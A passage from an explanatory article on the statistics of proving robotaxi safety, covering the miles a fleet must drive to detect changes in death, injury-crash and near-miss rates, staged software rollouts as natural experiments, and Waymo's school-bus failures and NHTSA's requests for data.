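to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that. If the national rate fell to 1.1, the requirement would rise to about 270 million. With one death along the way, it would be 395 million miles at the 1.2 rate.

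A crash between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national figure but appears in both cars' records. A robotaxi company that counts every fatal crash involving its cars therefore holds itself to a stricter standard than the national average. If it excludes crashes it considers someone else's fault, it needs a human benchmark with the same exclusion.

Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week in late 2025. At that pace, 250 million miles take about two and a half years, and no version of the software stays on the road that long. The release that removed the school-bus fault came eleven weeks after the one that introduced it, enough time for a fleet at this pace to drive 22 million miles. If the fleet were exactly as deadly as the average human driver, the expected number of deaths over that distance would be 0.26, with a 77% chance of none, so the absence of deaths under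 one version is almost no evidence about how deadly it is.

Combining the miles driven by successive versions gives a valid average of how safe the service was over the period, but that average can hide a new version that is less safe than the one before.

Detecting an improvement takes more driving still. Let a be the old version's rate of some event and b the new version's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version must drive roughly

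7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)² miles.

If the new version halves the rate, each version must drive a distance of 47 / a, which is far enough for the old one to have about 47 of the events.

| Event and old rate | Miles for each version | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Death, 1.2 per 100 million miles | 3.9 billion | 38 years |
| Injury crash, 1 per million miles | 47 million | 5 to 6 months |
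| Near miss, 1 per 10,000 miles | 470,000 | Less than two days |

The rates for injury crashes and near misses are only illustrative, but the table shows why companies judge updates by near misses and simulated collisions. Near misses happen often enough to count, but a fleet records only some kinds of them. If near misses fall, companies still have to check over a longer period whether injuries fall too.

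Injury crashes are a reasonable compromise as a measure for a large fleet if the improvement is big. If an update lowers the injury crash rate by a fifth instead of a half, detecting the improvement takes about 350 million miles of driving with each version.

Companies could learn more from the driving they already do by choosing at random which cars receive a software update first. The old and new versions would then face the same cities, weather and traffic, which would remove most confounders. Waymo installed the November 2025 fix in stages over 12 days, so for a while some of its cars had the old software and others the new. Its fleet drives about 3.4 million miles in 12 days, or 1.7 million for each version if the fleet is split evenly. That is far too few miles to compare rates of injury crashes, but plenty to compare rates of hard braking.

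It might also be enough for school buses. Waymo claims its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week (2026). A fleet that had 3,000 encounters a week and failed in one of every 500 would average six failures a week. If a repair had changed nothing, a week without a failure would happen only about once in 400 weeks. A company could therefore tell within weeks whether a repair had worked. Failures per encounter for each software version would show whether Waymo's repair worked, and when.

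The regulator, NHTSA, asked Waymo for figures of this kind in the Santa Monica case. It requested the number of times each car had driven through a school zone, the exact software version involved in each incident, and the date and purpose of every related design change over three years. The space under each question is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.
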